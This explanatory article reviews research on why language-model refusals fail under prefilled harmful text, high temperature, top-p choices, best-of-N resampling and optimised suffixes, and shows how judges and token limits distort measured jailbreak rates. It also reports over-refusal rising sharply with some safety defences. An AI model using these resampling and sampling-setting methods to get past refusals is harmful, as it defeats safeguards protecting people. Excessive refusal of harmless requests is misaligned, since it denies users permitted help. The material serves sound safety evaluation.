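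The method was still limited. Ma and colleagues tested it by supplying the first few tokens of a harmful reply after a refusal label. In models without this training, those few tokens removed most of the safety, which is more recent evidence of shallow alignment. The trained Llama model's protection faded gradually as the supplied text grew longer, and the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the untrained one. The method was designed for attackers who can write only the user's messages, so it does not solve the problem when people run an open model themselves.

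They also repeated Qi and colleagues' token-by-token comparison. The trained model diverged from an untrained model using the same format throughout the assessment, with the difference peaking near the label and then fading. Training had changed more than a stock phrase, but its effect was still concentrated in a short stretch before the reply.

### Does reasoning make refusals deeper?

Reasoning models write a long passage of working before they answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found little sign that this working helps models notice a harmful request and change course. They tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

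A simple classifier predicted from the model's internal activity at the first reasoning token whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. This is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random case that ends in refusal than to a random case that ends in compliance, and 0.5 is chance. The same kind of classifier did hardly better than chance when given only the text of the first token. The signal appeared near the end of the prompt, so the outcome in these models is largely predictable before they write anything.

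An early prediction is not a fault in itself, as Ri and colleagues point out, since some requests are easy to classify. It also doesn't prove that the early activity causes the outcome. A further experiment tested whether the reasoning could still change the result. The researchers cut reasoning passages off at different points and sampled eight final answers from each. If a share q of these answers are refusals, the disagreement among them is

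4 × q × (1 − q)

This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. If eight answers were chosen by coin flips, it would average 0.875. After a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. A value of 0.19 means that 95 out of 100 answers are the same.

A fifth of a long passage can be hundreds of tokens, so reasoning models aren't necessarily shallow in the original sense of depending on only the first few tokens. But most of their reasoning comes after the outcome is largely settled. Between 15% and 34% of the passages changed stance, for example from a sentence leaning towards refusal to one leaning towards compliance. In 71% to 92% of these changes, the likelihood of a refusal did not shift significantly.

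Turning on reasoning left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful. Where it changed the outcome, it mostly reduced one kind of error but increased another. Three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both.

Defences that act on the reasoning had similar effects. Adding a short safety reminder at the start of Olmo-3-7B-Think's reasoning cut its attack success rate from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. Training Qwen3-8B on its own safety reasoning cut attack success from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. The starting rates are high because Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts.

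Ri and colleagues did find some reasoning that changed the outcome. When a change of stance had a significant effect, it moved the answer in the stated direction 87% to 98% of the time. A training method could in principle reward such cases, but neither the reminders nor the retraining consistently made them more common. The study did not include larger or commercial models, and the researchers could not say at which stage of training the early signal arises.

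## Does a higher temperature make a model less safe?

Raising the temperature makes a model's refusals less consistent. Increases between 0 and 1 have no steady effect on how often harmful requests succeed. At temperature 2, seven open models tested in 2026 stopped refusing some requests that they had refused under greedy decoding, and the worst affected model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by about 10 percentage points. A much higher attack success rate of 84.3%, reported in 2024, comes from trying many settings on each request and counting only the worst answer.

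### How temperature changes the odds

Before each draw, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, its logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula gives the probabilities the model learned in training. A lower temperature widens the differences between the logits, so the most probable token gets a larger share of the probability, approaching 100% as T approaches 0. A higher temperature narrows the differences and makes the tokens' probabilities more equal.

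Suppose an answer can open with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 4. At temperature T, the probability of the compliant token is 1 / (1 + exp(4/T)). This is 0.03% at temperature 0.5, 1.8% at 1, 6.5% at 1.5 and 11.9% at 2. It never reaches 50%, because temperature cannot change which token is more probable.

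Where alignment is shallow, one such draw may be enough, which is how Qi and colleagues explain jailbreaks by random sampling.

The formula also applies when the compliant opening is the more likely one. If it leads by 1 logit, the model always complies under greedy decoding (temperature 0), but refuses 27% of the time at temperature 1 and 34% at 1.5. In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful requests, refusal leads by 4 logits on 90 and compliance leads by 1 on the other 10. The model fulfils 10 of the 100 at temperature 0, about 9 at both 0.5 and 1, and about 12 at 1.5. The total falls slightly before it rises, even though the outcome of every request becomes less certain with each increase in temperature.

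### Top-k, top-p and seeds

A high temperature also raises the probability of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. To avoid drawing them, the software can discard improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

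This cut can remove the compliant opening altogether. In the two-token example, suppose the software applies the temperature first and then top-p with p = 0.95. At temperature 1, the refusal opening has a probability of 98.2%, which exceeds the 95% threshold on its own, so the model never draws the compliant one. At 1.5, the refusal opening has a probability of only 93.5%, so both tokens stay in and the model draws the compliant one 6.5% of the time. The compliant opening's probability jumps from zero to about 5% at a temperature of about 1.36. Two studies that use the same temperature can therefore get different results if they cut off improbable tokens differently.

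The draws use pseudo-random numbers, and the seed is the number that starts the sequence. In principle, the same seed and settings reproduce the same answer. Changing the seed gives another draw from the same probabilities, so researchers repeat a test with several seeds to see how much the result varies by chance.

Without a suitable cutoff for unlikely tokens, very high temperatures mostly produce gibberish. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) first tried Llama 3.1 8B with its standard top-p setting. Their software flagged 70.5% of the answers as incoherent at temperature 1.5 and nearly all at 2. For the main experiment, they switched this model to a method that adapts the cutoff to the spread of the probabilities.

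### Refusals become less consistent

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model gives the same kind of answer to a request when only the sampling changes. Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from the public sets AdvBench and HarmBench, with no added jailbreaks. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds, which produced 70,080 answers. Larsen used no system prompt and switched off top-k and top-p. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, compliance or partial compliance (a hedged answer with limited information).

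The table gives the share of requests whose label changed between the five seeds at each temperature.

| Model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

For Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 8B, more than half of the increase occurs between temperatures of 0 and 0.3, and Qwen 3 8B hardly changes above that.

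Larsen also calculated a stability index for each request:

stability = number of answers with the most common label / number of answers

For example, one request for copyrighted content received 11 partial answers, 7 compliant ones and 2 refusals, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. The index measures consistency rather than safety, so a request that the model always fulfils has an index of 1, as does one that it always refuses.

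Averaged over the four models, the index fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1, meaning that the share of answers whose label differed from the most common one for their request rose from 2.3% to 5.8%. The change looks much larger in the table because a request counts as changed there if even one of its five answers differs.

The decline is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the effect is small. Larsen used a Friedman test, which ranks the four temperatures separately for each request and checks whether the rankings agree. The matching effect size, Kendall's W, is 0 if the requests have no ranking in common and 1 if all of them rank the temperatures in the same order. It equals the test statistic divided by its largest possible value:

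W = 396.81 / (3,504 × 3) = 0.038

Here 3,504 is the number of request-model combinations, and 3 is the number of temperatures minus one. With so many combinations, even a weak tendency is statistically significant.

### Less consistent does not mean more compliant

In the same four-model comparison, compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent answers at this temperature, which the judge would not count as compliance. In an experiment by Howard and colleagues, only 0.1% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to harmful requests at temperature 1 were incoherent or impossible to classify, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, Howard and colleagues discarded improbable tokens and only counted requests that the model refused under greedy decoding. Alternatively, random draws may have turned some compliant answers into refusals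 or partial answers, as in the example with 100 requests. Larsen did not test either explanation.

For more than half of the requests with changing labels, the answers varied only between refusals and partial answers, with no full compliance. Across all 20 answers to a request, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of requests on average. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, this fell to 11.4%.

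Requests for copyrighted material were the least stable. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests had an index below 0.8, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models may not consistently treat reproducing a protected text as harmful. Because stability varies so much by category, the overall figures are a poor guide to how often a model switches between refusing and answering requests for dangerous instructions.

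Random sampling can mislead anyone who tests a model only once per request. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy answer had the same label as the majority of five answers for 98.7% of requests. At temperature 1, the figure was 90.3%, so a test with one answer per request would mislabel about one request in ten. Some of these errors cancel out in the overall refusal rate, but they still matter to anyone who wants to know which requests the model refuses.

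### Noise from the computer and the judge

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet 4.9% to 12.0% of requests changed label at temperature 0. This is partly because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which causes tiny rounding differences. If two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then changes too. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical greedy answers to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

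Commercial services also give varying answers at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 prompts to two Anthropic models ten times each. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test included no harmful requests, and a change in wording doesn't necessarily mean a change in whether the model refuses.

The judge also added noise. Larsen found that it sometimes gave mixed labels even when all five greedy answers to a request were identical. This happened for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B, so the judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature 0. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

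Over all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama answers and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 answers. Five answers form ten pairs. One deviating label makes four of those pairs disagree, and a three-to-two split makes six disagree. If the judge was equally inconsistent on answers that were not identical, a rough estimate is that at higher temperatures it would have changed the label of about 1% of Llama's requests and 6% to 9% of Qwen's. These estimates may be too low, because the judge was probably less consistent on unusual answers than on standard refusals. Judge noise of this size could explain a considerable part of Qwen's 22.8%, but it cannot explain Llama's rise from 5.1% to 23.6%.

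### Newer models at temperature 2

Larsen tested models from 2024 and 2025 at temperatures no higher than 1. Howard and colleagues tested seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4, at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 with ten seeds each. Their 2,650 requests came from three public sets, and about half the requests were harmful. They switched off reasoning and limited answers to 128 tokens. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

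The researchers recorded which requests each model refused under greedy decoding, then measured how many of those it still refused under random sampling. The table gives the results for the largest set, 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests from the WildJailbreak collection. Despite the collection's name, these requests contain no jailbreak. The last two columns cover only the harmful requests.

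| Model | Greedy refusals kept, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Harmful requests refused, greedy | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 75.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 86.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.5% | 92.8% | 84.0% | 88.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96.7% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 94.0% | 90.6% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 78.6% |
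| Gemma-4-12B | 97.3% | 96.3% | 94.9% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 97.5% | 92.1% | 73.7% | 71.9% |

Every model lost more refusals with each increase in temperature, which is clearer evidence of a harmful effect than Larsen's results. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, lost the most at temperature 2, so greater size did not prevent the loss.

The overall refusal rate fell less than the number of lost refusals would suggest. Llama refused 73.7% of the harmful requests under greedy decoding. Keeping only 92.1% of those refusals would have lowered the rate to about 68%, but it was 71.9% at temperature 2 because the model sometimes refused requests it had fulfilled under greedy decoding. Sampling therefore changes outcomes in both directions, as the formula predicts, but more refusals are lost than gained. In the two smaller sets, however, Gemma-4-E2B refused slightly more harmful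 requests at temperature 2 than under greedy decoding.

A model can also stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. Incoherent text counts as a failure to refuse in the refusal rates, and up to 7.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers were incoherent, so its drop of nearly 10 points exaggerates the loss of safety. Coherent answers that aren't refusals can be harmless too. For requests that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues found that only 0.7% to 1.4% of answers became harmful at temperature 2.

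The judges may have made the models look slightly steadier than they were. Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, and the majority agreed with the judges on 45. In the other five cases, the judges recorded a refusal where most of the researchers saw none.

### Why most refusals survive

Temperature changes the wording of refusals much more than their number. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of 100 harmful requests from one set, and 87 of those refusals began with the same four words of apology. At temperature 2, 43% of its answers to such requests differed from the greedy answer within the first four tokens. Yet the model kept 93.4% of its refusals on this set in the main experiment.

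The next table shows what happened to all the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding.

| Type of answer | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent answer that is not a refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

If refusals were detected only by searching for standard refusal openings, the share of failures would appear to almost double, from 27.5% to 52.7%. Based on the three judge models' labels, the share of coherent answers that were not refusals rose by only 1.9 points. Studies that detect refusals by their phrasing can therefore greatly overstate the effect of temperature.

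This also qualifies the idea of shallow alignment. A model that doesn't sample its usual apology often still refuses, because it has other ways to begin a refusal. As in the reasoning models Ri and colleagues studied, a simple classifier could predict refusals under greedy decoding from internal activity at the end of the prompt. Its AUROC here was at least 0.992 for all seven models. Temperature only affects the sampling that follows, and many different refusals may already be probable by then.

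### When the request already contains a jailbreak

The experiments so far used plain requests that the models usually refuse. Monteuuis and colleagues tested five open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on requests that four automated attacks had turned into jailbreaks. The attacks repeatedly vary a request, have another model rewrite it, or spread it over several messages.

When the researchers changed the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 while testing finished jailbreaks, the attack success rate changed by at most 18 percentage points, with no consistent trend. Different attacks worked best at different temperatures. When they varied the temperature during the search for jailbreaks, the rate changed by at most 14 points for the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Only the 70-billion-parameter model showed a mild, steady rise, of at most 18 points.

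Temperature's inconsistent effect fits the softmax formula. A jailbreak that works under greedy decoding has already made compliance more probable than refusal at the decisive point. A higher temperature then makes refusal more likely, but it helps jailbreaks that narrowly fail under greedy decoding. This is an inference from the formula, since the researchers did not measure the probabilities of individual tokens.

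Monteuuis and colleagues have too little evidence for their conclusion that studies don't need to report the target's temperature. According to the main text, the evaluation used only 10 requests, so with five seeds each rate rests on about 50 runs. (An appendix mentions 1,000 requests, but this doesn't fit the statement that a single changed result is worth 10 points.) If the true success rate is 50%, two sets of 50 independent runs can easily differ by up to 20 points by chance. Changing the seed moved the rate by up to 20 points in most comparisons. The evaluation could have missed a temperature effect of 5 or 10 points, though probably not one as large as the increase from 10% to 40% that the researchers use to introduce the problem.

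The result applies only to the temperature of the model under attack. The judge's temperature had a much larger effect in the same experiments. The researchers also note that their target models have relatively limited safety training and that commercial models may behave differently.

### Why one test reached 84%

Qi and colleagues' 2024 results look incompatible with these modest effects. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by varying the temperature, top-k and top-p, without changing the harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 54.9% of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, the set they used for most of their tests, and on 84.3% of those in another set, MaliciousInstruct.

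The appendix to their paper explains most of the difference. For each request, they tried 20 temperatures, nine values of top-k and 20 values of top-p, and drew one answer for each setting. An automatic scorer rated the answers, and only the most unsafe one counted, so an attack succeeded if even one answer was harmful. Varying one setting at a time would give 49 answers per request, and trying every combination would give 3,600. Which of the two they did is unclear from the description.

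Even 49 attempts make a big difference. If each answer independently had a 3.7% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be

1 − (1 − 0.037)^49 = 84%

The calculation shows only that a model can refuse nearly every time and still fail this kind of test. The 3.7% isn't an estimate of the model's actual failure rate, because real requests differ in how easily they succeed.

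No temperature was above 1, so no setting made the probabilities flatter than those the model had learned. The researchers also left the system prompt blank, whereas their ordinary safety tests used Llama 2's official system prompt, which emphasises safety. In the ordinary tests, with one answer per request, a temperature of 0.9 and a fairly strict top-p, the model gave harmful answers to no more than 1.5% of the HEx-PHI requests. The attack differed from these tests in the number of answers, the settings and the system prompt, so the 84.3% cannot be attributed to temperature.

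Comparing two versions of the model is more informative because both went through the same procedure. After recovery training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, the attack success rate fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct and from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI. None of the training requests appeared in either set. The training also contained no examples of unusual sampling settings, so the improvement supports the explanation that random draws had worked by getting the model past its usual opening.

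## What happens when the same request is sampled many times?

A model that refuses a harmful request 99 times out of 100 will probably fulfil it at least once if someone asks 100 times. Across a set of requests, the share that succeeds at least once also rises with the number of attempts, but usually much more slowly than the average success rate would suggest, because a few requests account for most of the successes. Text designed to weaken refusals makes this share rise much faster.

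### One request

Let p be the probability that one answer to a request is harmful. If the draws are independent, the probability that k answers in a row are all harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each draw has a 1% chance, p, of producing a compliant response instead of a refusal, the chance of getting at least one compliant response is 9.6% after 10 draws, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. As a rule of thumb, this chance reaches about 63% when the number of draws equals 1/p. The value of p varies most from request to request, but it also depends on the model, the wording and the sampling settings, including the temperature.

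### Why the average misleads

Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful requests. In a single draw, 900 of them each have a 0.01% chance of succeeding, 90 have a 1% chance and 10 have a 50% chance, so the average is 0.6%. The table shows the expected number of requests in each group that succeed at least once, and the number the formula would give if every request had the average probability.

| Draws per request | Of the 900 | Of the 90 | Of the 10 | Share of all 1,000 | If all shared the average |
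|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 10 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 9 | 57 | 10 | 7.6% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 86 | 90 | 10 | 18.6% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 569 | 90 | 10 | 66.9% | 100% |

The ten easiest requests account for five of the six successes expected in the first round. After about ten draws each, all ten have succeeded at least once, and further draws on them add nothing to the share of requests that have succeeded. Estimating that share from the average probability treats their high probability as if it were spread across every request, so the estimate is too high whenever the probabilities differ.

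A single draw can also rank two models in the wrong order. A second model that fulfils each of these requests with a probability of 0.3% looks twice as safe as the first after one draw. After 100 draws, however, it has fulfilled 26% of the requests at least once, compared with 7.6% for the first.

### How small probabilities produce a power law

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues attacked several commercial models by sending each request thousands of times with small random changes. For most models, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded after k attempts eventually shrank roughly as a power law, k^(−b), where b is a constant, so every tenfold increase in attempts divided the remaining share by about the same factor. This is puzzling because the chance that any single request has not yet succeeded is (1 − p)^k, where p is its chance of success per attempt, and this shrinks exponentially,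 which is much faster than a power law.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues attributed the difference to the spread of p across requests. They reanalysed the data for 159 of the requests and confirmed that each followed the exponential formula and that the power law appeared only in the average.

If, for example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the share without a success after k draws is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is exactly 1/(k + 1). That share is 9.1% after 10 draws, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. If every request instead had a p of 50%, the same average, the share would already be below 0.1% after 10 draws. Requests with p well above 1/k have almost all succeeded by the k-th draw, so those that remain mostly have p below about 1/k. The curve therefore depends on how many requests have a very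 small p.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general rule. If the density of requests near p = 0 has the form C × p^(b−1), then for large k

share without a success ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Here C is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The even spread is the case b = 1. With b = 0.5, more requests have a tiny p, so ten times as many draws divide the remaining share by only about 3.2. The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a lasting power law implies this kind of spread.

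The explanation also covers an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose curve fell faster than a power law. This model had fulfilled every request within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests to slow the curve's fall. These models date from 2024, so their success rates are out of date, but the mathematics doesn't depend on those rates.

### Forecasting from a small test

The requests that matter most after many draws are the hardest to measure. If a request has a p of 0.01%, 100 draws will usually produce no harmful answer, and a tester who estimates p by counting will record it as zero. In the example with 1,000 requests, a forecast from such estimates would stay at about 7.6% for 1,000 draws, although the true figure is 18.6%. Using the average instead gives a forecast that is too high.

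Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the whole spread at once. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose parameter α sets the number of very hard requests. After a test with n draws per request, they forecast the share that will have succeeded after N draws as

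1 − (1 − share after n draws) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 draws and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 draws is 84%.

They tested this with 159 requests, three attacks, two judges and two target models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Forecasts from 100 draws to 1,000 missed the measured rate by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points when they estimated each request separately. The largest miss was about 6 points. The improvement is convincing for a tenfold extrapolation, but it is weak evidence for a thousandfold one.

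Which attack worked better also depended on the number of draws. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often in one draw than suffixes written by a specially trained model. By 15 draws, the random changes had succeeded on more requests than the suffixes. After 1,000 draws, they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes, according to one judge.

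### Added text and exponential growth

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) compared plain requests with requests containing added text designed to weaken refusals, which they call prompt injection. In one version, they used a search to find a single suffix and added it to every request. In the other, a search produced separate, more natural-looking text for each request. Both searches used an older model, Vicuna-7B, rather than the models being tested.

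The researchers tested five Llama and OLMo models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and an OpenAI model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5. They took 520 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench and sampled up to 128 answers per request at a temperature of 0.6. Without the added text, the attack success rate (the share of requests with at least one success) rose toward 100% roughly as a power law with more samples, which the researchers call polynomial growth. With the added text, it rose toward 100% much faster in the open models, which they call exponential growth.

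A short calculation covers both cases. Halder and colleagues assume that the draws are independent and that p has a lowest possible value, p_min. They also assume that the share of requests close to this minimum follows a power law with exponent ν. For large k, it follows that

share without a success ≈ A × k^(−ν) × (1 − p_min)^k

where A is a constant. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, p_min is 0, the last factor is 1 and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a real chance of success, the last factor soon dominates. For Llama 3.2 3B with the optimised suffix, the safest requests had about a 90% chance of a safe answer, so p_min was about 10%. The last factor is then 0.5% after 50 draws.

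The OpenAI model stayed close to a power law even with the added text. Halder and colleagues conclude that the type of growth depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. Their explanation is plausible, but only one commercial model supports the contrast, and it differs from the open models in many other ways.

### A model borrowed from physics

The formula doesn't explain why p is spread this way. To suggest a reason, Halder and colleagues built a toy model from the theory of spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact in random and conflicting ways.

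In the toy model, an answer is a string of tokens that can each be only +1 or −1. The prompt sets random interactions between the tokens, and these give every string an energy. Strings with low energy are the most probable, and they form clusters of similar strings. One cluster counts as unsafe, and clusters with more probability are more likely to be chosen for this role. Adding attack text corresponds to switching on a magnetic field of strength h, which changes the energy of a string σ to

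H_h(σ) = H(σ) − h × sum over positions i of σ_i × τ_i

Here H is the original energy and τ is a string in the unsafe cluster. The more tokens σ shares with τ, the more the field lowers σ's energy, so strings like τ become more probable.

When the field is absent or weak, the unsafe cluster's probability varies widely between prompts and is almost zero for some, which produces the power law. A strong field moves most of the probability into the unsafe cluster for every prompt, so no prompt remains almost perfectly safe and the growth becomes exponential.

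The derivation assumes very long strings. Under a strong field, it also assumes that the logarithm of the chance of a safe answer, divided by the string's length, varies little between prompts. Halder and colleagues supported the second assumption with simulations but did not prove it. Their main simulation used strings of only 24 tokens and 1,024 sets of random interactions. It agreed with the weak-field formula and showed exponential growth under strong fields.

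In the language models, stronger attacks tended to raise both ν and p_min, as the toy model predicts. However, any other mechanism that spread p in the same way would produce the same curves. The experiments therefore support the short calculation more than the comparison with magnets.

The ends of the curves also depend on very few requests. Each of the 520 requests is 0.19% of the total, and the researchers' calculations could not resolve shares below about 0.1%.

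### Is the exponential growth a property of the model or of the test?

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the power law and the explanation of the exponential growth. The main experiment used 400 AdvBench requests and up to 10,000 draws on two Qwen2.5 models, adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the request for each draw.

Under a power law, the exponent may rise at first but should then settle at a fixed value. It rose from 0.1 at two draws to more than 2 at several hundred, without levelling off. Biroli proposes that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. Fitted to 100 draws, this distribution predicted the remaining share at up to 10,000 draws to within a factor of about 1.2. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9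 on the two models.

Biroli also argues that exponential growth appears in any finite test. Every list contains a hardest request, and once the others have succeeded, the only remaining chance of failure is that request's (1 − p)^k. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the list, the exponential stage began earlier for smaller subsets, as this argument predicts.

The strength of this evidence depends on the judge. People who checked 500 answers agreed with only 14% of the main judge's "harmful" labels, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. Under the stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded, and the exponential stage did not appear within 10,000 draws. Repeated sampling also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, 63% of requests will seem to have succeeded after 1,000 draws even if the model never gives a harmful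 answer, unless the tester requires repeated success.

Biroli did not test optimised suffixes and excludes them from the theory. The objection therefore does not undermine the main observation of Halder and colleagues, because added text made the same list of requests succeed in far fewer draws. It remains uncertain whether p_min is a limit for harmful requests in general or only the lowest value among the few hundred requests tested.

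### A service with millions of users

The average is the right figure for predicting the total number of harmful answers. If a service receives a million harmful requests a month in the same mix as the 1,000 in the example, it will give about 6,000 harmful answers, about 5,000 of them to the ten easiest requests.

If the developer retrains the model to always refuse those ten requests, the total number of harmful answers falls by 83%, but the share of requests that succeed at least once in 100 draws falls only from 7.6% to 6.6%. The total matters more for abusive messages, where each answer does separate harm, while the share may matter more for dangerous instructions that one user could publish.

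A test before release can easily miss rare failures. If a tester samples 1,000 harmful requests at random and sees no harmful answer, the average failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a million harmful requests would produce 3,000 harmful answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces a certain behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. They then look at the highest probabilities instead of the average. The highest probability in a set grows predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can extend the trend beyond the test. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested.

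*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for a related question, the chance that at least one of n future queries has a risk above some threshold:

1 − (share of queries at or below the threshold)^n

If only one query in 100,000 has more than a 10% chance of a harmful answer, a service that receives a million queries will almost certainly receive at least one such query. The paper tested its forecasts on 7,725 queries, using 30% of them to predict the risk of the rest. The set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 original queries, so it was less varied than 7,725 unrelated queries would be.

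Both methods assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. Feng and colleagues note that a different mix of requests can change their whole forecast. The mix would change, for example, if a new jailbreak spread among users.

### When the draws are not independent

The formula for repeated draws assumes that each attempt starts afresh. Within one conversation this is often false, since Jordan found that an earlier refusal can raise or lower compliance with the next request. With greedy decoding, repeated answers are nearly identical, so further draws add little. If the draws affect one another, the chance of at least one harmful answer becomes

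1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

where p_j is the probability that the j-th answer is harmful, given that all earlier ones were harmless.

A provider can lower the chance of success on later attempts by reacting to repetition. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the provider blocks an account after ten attempts. The chance of at least one success then stays at 9.6% instead of reaching 63% after 100 attempts. If the provider stores the first refusal and returns it whenever the same text arrives again, the chance stays at 1%. Slightly different wording would count as new text, so the provider would have to recognise requests with the same meaning.

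Limiting attempts per account does not limit the total across all users. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who is stopped after ten attempts has a 0.1% chance of getting one. If 1,000 unconnected users each make ten attempts at the same request, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

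## How do token limits and judges change the measured failure rate?

A token limit stops an answer after a fixed number of tokens. It normally doesn't affect whether a model starts to refuse, but it determines how much text the judge labels. The choice of judge can affect the measured failure rate even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that one kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to one judge and 2.7% according to another.

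### What a limit changes

The program running the model counts tokens as it samples them and stops at the limit. In ordinary decoding, the limit isn't part of the model's input, so it doesn't change the probability of any token before the cut. With the same random draws, a 100-token answer is the first 100 tokens of the 500-token answer.

Unlike a token limit, a length requested in the prompt is part of the model's input, so it can change the probability of every token. A user who asks for three sentences about bread gets a different answer, not the start of a longer one. Such a request can also weaken refusals. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, harmless formatting instructions, including word limits, sometimes made OLMo 2 comply. A token limit would also become part of the input if a service wrote it into the system prompt.

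### How a cut changes the label

The next table shows how two judges would label four invented answers. The first judge counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a refusal phrase. The second looks for harmful content and makes no mistakes. The token limit cuts off the second half of each answer.

| Full answer | Phrase judge, cut | Phrase judge, full | Content judge, cut | Content judge, full |
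|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, then complies | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Harmful |
| Complies, then refuses | Harmful | Refusal | Harmful | Harmful |
| Reasons at length, then complies | Harmful | Harmful | Unfinished | Harmful |
| Reasons at length, then refuses | Harmful | Refusal | Unfinished | Refusal |

Some refusals come only after harmful text. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) examines requests that break off mid-sentence and reports that the models typically completed the sentence with harmful text before refusing. A short token limit would cut off the refusal and leave the harmful text.

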